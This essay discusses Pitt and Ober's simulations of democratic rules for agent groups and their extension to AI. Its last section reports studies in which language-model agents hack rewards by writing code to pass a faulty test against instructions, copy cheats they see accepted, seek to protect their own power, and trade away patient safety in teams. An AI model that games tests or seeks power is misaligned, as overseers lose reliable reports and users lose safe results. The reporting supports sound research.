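Bright lines against a representative don't protect a minority from its fellow citizens. Pitt and Mertzani explore this danger in a variant called MalDemopolis, where the rule on citizenship can be changed. All the agents prefer to avoid tyranny, but they belong to two types, A and B, with opposed preferences on another matter. They first play a game over a "partial good", which benefits only part of the population, and then an "elimination" game in which citizenship is at stake.

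| Quorum | Wins when A and B are 50 and 50 | Wins when A and B are 51 and 49 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | A 51%, B 49% | A 90%, B 10% |
| 0.66 | A 52%, B 48% | A 95%, B 5% |

An even split gives nearly even results, but a lead of just two agents gives the larger side nine wins in ten. Raising the quorum strengthens the larger side's position rather than protecting the minority. The likely explanation is that the quorum sets how many agents must take part, not how many must agree. The smaller side sometimes has more voters present by chance, and this happens less often when attendance is higher.

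A lead of 51 agents to 49 is too small to produce so large an advantage in a single vote. If 60 of the 100 agents attended at random, the 51 would have a majority in about 52 per cent of votes and the 49 in about 33 per cent, with the rest tied. Repeated votes on membership could produce the larger gap, because each member the majority removes makes the next vote easier for it to win.

A household that loses an ordinary vote, such as one on street lighting, can look for allies and try again next year. It can't do that if it loses its citizenship, because it can no longer vote. Pitt and Mertzani therefore conclude that a group should keep questions about partial goods separate from questions about citizenship. Entrenchment does this by letting the majority decide the first kind but not the second.

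The citizenship rule also protects the other entrenched rules. Suppose, as in Nomic, that members may unlock an immutable rule only by a unanimous vote. If a simple majority can expel members, it can expel everyone who objects and then vote unanimously.

MalDemopolis makes a good case for an entrenched citizenship rule, but it doesn't test whether the rule would survive. A human majority can ignore a constitutional rule that a program can make impossible to change. Demopolis would then depend on enough members of the majority siding with the minority, which brings the argument back to civic dignity and education.

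### Agents that all dislike tyranny

Pitt's article in Technology and Society explains that Ober starts with a favourable choice of citizens. He imagines a population in which dislike of tyranny follows a bell curve, and draws the founders from those who dislike it most. *Self-governing systems* acknowledges that without this selection, some members may want an ultimate boss and reject shared rule as illegitimate.

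Survey evidence gives the assumption some support. Ober cites the World Values Survey, in which people in each of 34 countries rated living in a democracy as very important, from above 7 out of 10 in Russia to above 9 in Sweden. But he notes that people mean different things by democracy. Someone could give it a high score and still want a leader nobody can remove.

The theory also depends on citizens being capable of governing. The political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels argue that a popular idea of democracy as rule by the people relies on an unrealistic view of voters' knowledge and judgement. Ober answers that their work deals mainly with American voting and group ideology, not with common interests, and he leaves readers to decide whether it defeats his theory. The simulations can't settle this dispute, because the programmers decided what the agents could understand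 and how they would respond.

In the abstract of a talk, Pitt writes that the experiments demonstrate how an open system based on basic democracy can mitigate the risks of oligarchy, autocracy and majoritarian tyranny. The claim is reasonable for software whose agents resemble those in the simulation. For people, the experiments mainly test whether Ober's rules are consistent, meaning whether a programmer can state them exactly and whether they produce the intended results among the kind of citizens Ober describes.

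Such a test is still useful, because the theory can fail it. Rules that collapsed among agents who all disliked tyranny would have little chance in a less favourable population, and the self-appointing director exposed a gap in the participation rule. Success is weaker evidence, since the agents in these experiments cheat only in ways their programmers thought of. Pitt and Mertzani note that learning and innovation in Athens came from within the system. Real citizens could invent a new defence against a director who keeps reappointing friends, and the director could then find a way around it.

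## Democracy as a design requirement and its extension to AI

Based on the simulations, Pitt and Ober recommend that engineers adopt what they call democracy by design. It is a form of value-sensitive design, which Friedman, Hendry and Borning (2017), in *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods*, describe as taking systematic account of human values throughout the design of a technology. Designers have worked this way since the mid-1990s, for instance on privacy in web browsers.

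Engineers usually distinguish what a system must do, such as store electricity, from how well it must do it, such as respond within a second. In his article in Technology and Society, Pitt adds a third level for human values, which he calls "supra-functional". The designer chooses a value, such as privacy or democracy, and builds the system around it instead of adding it to a finished product.

Whether voting is built in from the start or added later makes a practical difference. Suppose a company supplies the electricity village with software that has a single administrator account, and promises to add voting later. When the company adds it, members can only vote to ask the administrator to act. Under democracy by design, no account could change the allocation rule without a recorded vote, from the start.

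### The eight principles

Pitt and Mertzani list eight principles of democracy by design and connect each to a result from SimDemopolis. They state the principles only as headings, which leaves some room for interpretation.

| Principle | Likely meaning | Result from the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prevention rather than re-invention | Build in safeguards before anyone seizes power | Equal sharing of roles was only "quasi-stable" |
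| 2. Democracy is neither an end-state nor the default | Expect to maintain it for as long as the system runs | The same result; more links also gave agents more chances to misbehave |
| 3. Seamless transfer of power | Office-holders leave on time and successors take over smoothly | Fixed rules for making and repealing other rules restrained autocracy |
| 4. No compromise on democratic process | Keep citizenship out of disputes over ordinary benefits | In MalDemopolis, a majority of 51 to 49 won at least nine times in ten |
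| 5. Visibility, inclusivity, transparency and accountability | Let members see what others do and hold them to account | More links made others likelier to observe misconduct |
| 6. Interdependence of diversity | Protect minorities, because different groups need each other | MalDemopolis again, and the effect of links on the sharing of roles |
| 7. Education in shared benefits | Teach members what they gain by cooperating | The participation rule alone could not stop the self-appointing director |
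| 8. Evaluation of procedures | Examine how the group decides, and don't rely on one score | The Gini index could not separate refusing a role from clinging to one |

The third and fourth principles are precise enough to test in a real system. An engineer can end an allocator's term and see whether the old password still works, or propose expelling a household by ordinary vote and see whether the software rejects the motion. The fifth is partly checkable, since it is easy to find out whether every household can read the record of withdrawals but harder to tell whether anyone has to answer for what it shows. An inspector could check the eighth by looking for regular reviews. An article on "algorithmic reflexive governance" in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2020) proposes periodic scrutiny of any arrangement that has become stable, and a designer could set a fixed date for it.

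The other four principles are closer to advice. No test could show that a system accepts that democracy isn't the default. An inspector could count the lessons a village holds for its members, but couldn't easily tell whether anyone now sees the point of cooperating. The seventh principle also has the weakest evidence. The example of the self-appointing director showed that the participation rule was insufficient, but not that education would have made up for its shortcomings.

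Democracy by design can also conflict with privacy by design. A public record of withdrawals helps neighbours catch cheats, but it also lets them work out when a family is on holiday. The eight headings don't specify how much neighbours should be able to see.

### An office with an energy-saving agent

*Self-governing systems* extends the work from simulated programs to groups that include both people and AI agents. Pitt, Mertzani and Ober expect AI to move from being a tool to advising and supervising people and administering their affairs, possibly with no outside oversight. An adviser influences what people consider, and an administrator applies the rules to them, so AI in these positions has power over the other members even if it has no vote.

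Their definition of a self-governing system allows members to pursue private as well as common interests. The members can communicate reliably, but they need not share all their values or be equally competent. Their rules should cover:

- who may join and what the group expects of them
- how the group carries out its ordinary business
- how it changes its rules
- how it pools knowledge and acts on it
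- who keeps reliable records
- how it monitors conduct and settles disputes, with a right of appeal
- what limits and rights apply to self-government
- how the group deals with outsiders.

One of their examples is a shared office. An AI agent with the goal of saving energy turns off the lights and heating. The workers want to be warm and to see what they are doing, so they turn everything back on. Neither side is malfunctioning. They need a rule, perhaps a minimum temperature during working hours, and a way to revise it when the weather or the workforce changes.

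In this example, it also matters whom the agent works for. If the landlord pays the heating bill and set the agent's goal, the workers' dispute is really with the landlord, who isn't in the office and never agreed to their rules. *Self-governing systems* takes this concern from Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In 1954 Wiener warned that some people could use governing machines "to increase their control over the rest of the human race". On this view, the danger does not depend on the machine having ambitions of its own. In the office, it would be useful to check who can change the agent's goal. If only the landlord can, a vote by the workers on the heating will have little effect.

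### Five concerns about people's place in the system

The first of Pitt, Mertzani and Ober's five concerns is agency, people's capacity to choose and act for themselves. If the software offers the workers 17, 18 or 19 degrees, it has already made most of the decision. Users of early text editors similarly complained that the program fixed the mode they were working in and constrained what they could do. People may also defer to software because they think it is cleverer than they are.

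The second is voluntary association. For consent to a group's rules to be legitimate, members must know what they are agreeing to, have a real say and be free to leave. Few employees can leave a job over the heating, so their consent is weak from the start. AI can also weaken the relationships that hold a group together. Students now use language models to write to professors, and professors use them to summarise the many messages they receive. Two colleagues whose AI assistants negotiate over the thermostat might never find out that one of them has poor circulation.

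The paper uses "empowerment" to mean that members know they have power over the rules and can use it. They should be able to abandon a form of government that no longer works, and to resist a slide into a worse one. Innovation is the capacity to invent new rules. For example, an AI agent could simulate the effect of having one warm room and one cool one, and the workers could judge whether they would like it. But if only people who are good with the software can make proposals, they become gatekeepers.

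The last of the five concerns is metrics. An agent that counts only the energy it saves will score best in a dark, empty building. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being informative once people treat it as a target, and *Self-governing systems* recommends that groups keep their metrics open to change. The paper gives reasons to worry about all five problems but reports no experiment on any of them, so it does not show how often they occur.

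### Should an AI agent be a citizen?

Pitt, Mertzani and Ober treat AI systems as agents but not as persons. In their view, an AI system has no will of its own and no rights, and its "values" are those its developers encoded. They therefore give human values priority as long as AI systems are not persons. For example, a rule that threatened members with termination would not affect a program the way it would affect a human.

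They are more cautious about what might happen later. Constitutional choice is a bargain among members who see each other as equals, and they doubt whether AI will or should become such an equal. They note that the law already treats companies as persons, so a state could declare a program a citizen of some kind. But they warn that it might be inherently unsafe for AI to intervene in constitutional choices or in decisions about who is a citizen.

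Programs are easy to copy, which is a reason to share this caution whatever one thinks about machine minds. If each copy had a vote, the side with 49 members in MalDemopolis could win by starting three more, and whoever could afford the most computers would control the constitution.

Denying AI a vote would prevent this, but it would leave most of the five concerns unaddressed. The energy agent in the office could narrow the options or choose what to measure without a vote. Giving priority to human values also doesn't settle what to do when humans disagree, as the landlord and the workers do. The paper's definition seems to require every member to agree to the rules voluntarily, but it is hard to see how a program without a will could do so. It may be clearer to say that the people agree to the rules and then make the software follow them.

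### Practical objections

Somebody has to write the first rules before there is a procedure for agreeing on them. *Self-governing systems* describes a version of this as the "boundary problem", in which citizens decide who counts as a citizen, but the first ones had to appoint themselves. In software, the supplier would probably write the first rules, and Pitt says that systems should be "supplied" on the basis of basic democracy. The authors answer that consent must be informed and revocable, and that later members can revise the rules they inherit. This works for ordinary rules but less well for entrenched ones, because the supplier decides which rules the members will find hardest to change.

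Owners of existing platforms have little reason to give up control, and Pitt doesn't expect to persuade them. In an article in *Technology and Society*, he argues that private ownership of the means of coordination can harm a community, and suggests non-profit public services held in trust for tasks such as organising meetings or collecting donations. Pitt and Mertzani (2024), in *Societal Implications*, sketch a technical route that they call "ethical platformisation". A community downloads a platform from a shared repository, adapts it with plug-ins and hosts it itself, so it can change the rules without an owner's permission. In this sketch, members still get the phone apps from an app store, whose owner could refuse to carry them. A community would also have to pay for hosting and persuade people to leave a platform their friends use.

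Participation takes time. According to the article on reflexive governance in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2020), a member of a community energy system may have to weigh investments, deal with third parties and help resolve disputes, on top of producing and using electricity. At an hour a week, each household would spend 52 hours a year on this work, and a village of 20 households would spend more than 1,000. Some villagers would surely rather pay a slightly higher bill than spend that time.

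Pitt and Ober's work offers several partial answers to the problem that participation takes time and effort. Ober allows delegation, and *Self-governing systems* includes the mental effort that politics demands among the things a group should weigh. An article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017) recommends that members choose the issues they care about, and that the system reward participation and spare them excessive technical detail. Pitt, Mertzani and Ober also point to parkrun, a weekly volunteer-run running event, where past attendance is the best predictor of future attendance. Perhaps taking part becomes a habit, but the same pattern would appear if keen runners kept coming because they like running. Even if it is a habit, it may not carry over to less enjoyable activities, such as meetings about tariffs. If busy people stay away, decisions will again fall to the few with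 spare time.

Voting is also a poor way to handle an emergency, because members can't wait for a quorum while their shared battery overheats. Pitt, Mertzani and Ober put safety first among the aims of government, and would let a group switch to another form of rule in a crisis if enforceable limits stop the temporary rulers from staying on. They don't specify who declares the crisis or when it ends, and a would-be autocrat would exploit both gaps. It would be better for the members to vote in advance, on expert advice, on the temperature at which the battery shuts down. The software could then shut it down at once, and the members could review the decision later. Ober's entrenchment rule would stop a majority from disabling the cut-off to get more electricity.

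### Evidence from groups of language models

Three studies of language-model agents are relevant to these proposals, though none tests Pitt and Ober's own rules. In each study, the researchers chose which arrangements to compare instead of letting the agents write and revise a constitution.

*Democracy-in-Silico* (Srinivasan and Patapati, 2025) is the closest in subject. It simulated a small state with 17 agents: ten citizens, four legislators, a prime minister, a news outlet and a mediator. The agents had detailed personalities, including traumas and hidden agendas, and went through ten legislative sessions with a budget crisis and a water shortage. A program scanned their statements and proposals for signs that they were protecting their own power, such as calls to ban the opposition, and weighted each sign by severity.

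| Arrangement | Power-protection score | Policies enacted | Change in citizens' welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak charter, free debate | 1.85 | 2 | −0.21 |
| Charter of principles, free debate | 0.92 | 6 | +0.05 |
| Charter of principles, mediated debate | 0.45 | 9 | +0.18 |

The charter required the legislators to include minorities, state trade-offs openly and put public welfare first. It halved the score, and adding an AI mediator halved it again. The results give only modest support to the idea that institutions can restrain agents with bad motives. Srinivasan and Patapati put the charter in the agents' instructions, so the agents may have learned mainly to avoid the kind of language the program counted. They also ran each arrangement only a few times. And the mediator drafted the compromises, which is the sort of influence that worries Pitt, Mertzani and Ober.

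Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied whether agents take responsibility for a shared result. In *Aligning AI Teams*, they compared single agents with teams of a manager and eight programmers, all running the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch 95 per cent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could meet both targets, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95 per cent of them meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each, so even if the program discharged everyone else at $500 each, the average would be at least $1,445.

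Teams gave up more safety than single agents did. With the most capable model, Mythos Preview, teams caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than single agents did. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and only one to five points with the two least capable. The pattern did not hold for a second task, a news recommender, where Mythos Preview had the smallest gap.

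Much of the trouble with the sepsis program came from agents keeping to their own part of the job. They tested the whole program less often and were less likely to fix a problem when they saw one. Once Srinivasan and colleagues allowed for these differences, the single agent's average advantage shrank from 24 points to 4. This explanation fitted the recommender task less well.

The most reliable remedy was to name one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file, and have the manager write a safety document for everyone. On the sepsis task, this increased the share of cases caught by 32 percentage points compared with an ordinary team. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, and neither did telling every programmer that safety was their personal responsibility.

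That last result poses a problem for the participation rule in SimDemopolis. Members can have equal shares of official roles with one person in charge at a time, but a duty given to everyone at once may not get done. A village could appoint a safety officer for a fixed term and let members dismiss that officer. Srinivasan and colleagues did not test whether such a lead would stay honest. Their agents all worked towards a common goal, so the lead had no reason to abuse the post, whereas the self-appointing director in SimDemopolis had one.

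*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) makes the fifth principle, visibility, look more complicated. In 17 experiments, Vaid gave 20,111 agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong. Agents could honestly fail the test or report it, or they could cheat by writing code to get past it, which the instructions forbade.

Seven per cent of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34 per cent of the agents who then saw those cheats in the record cheated.

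Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. After three rounds, the overall rate was 12 per cent when honest agents gave warnings and 30 per cent when they did not. The timing of warnings also mattered in a separate experiment with small teams, where 20 per cent of agents cheated after a warning if the record had not already marked the cheat as accepted, but 82 per cent did if it had.

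Most of these experiments used a single OpenAI model, and all used programming problems. One of the other models, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. So the outcome depends on the members as well as on what they can see, much as Demopolis depends on founders who dislike tyranny.

Links between agents exposed misconduct in SimDemopolis, but they can also spread it, because agents may copy the misconduct they notice. A public record of withdrawals could help the village catch a household whose software takes too much electricity. But if the record also shows that the household kept the electricity, the neighbours' software may start taking too much as well.
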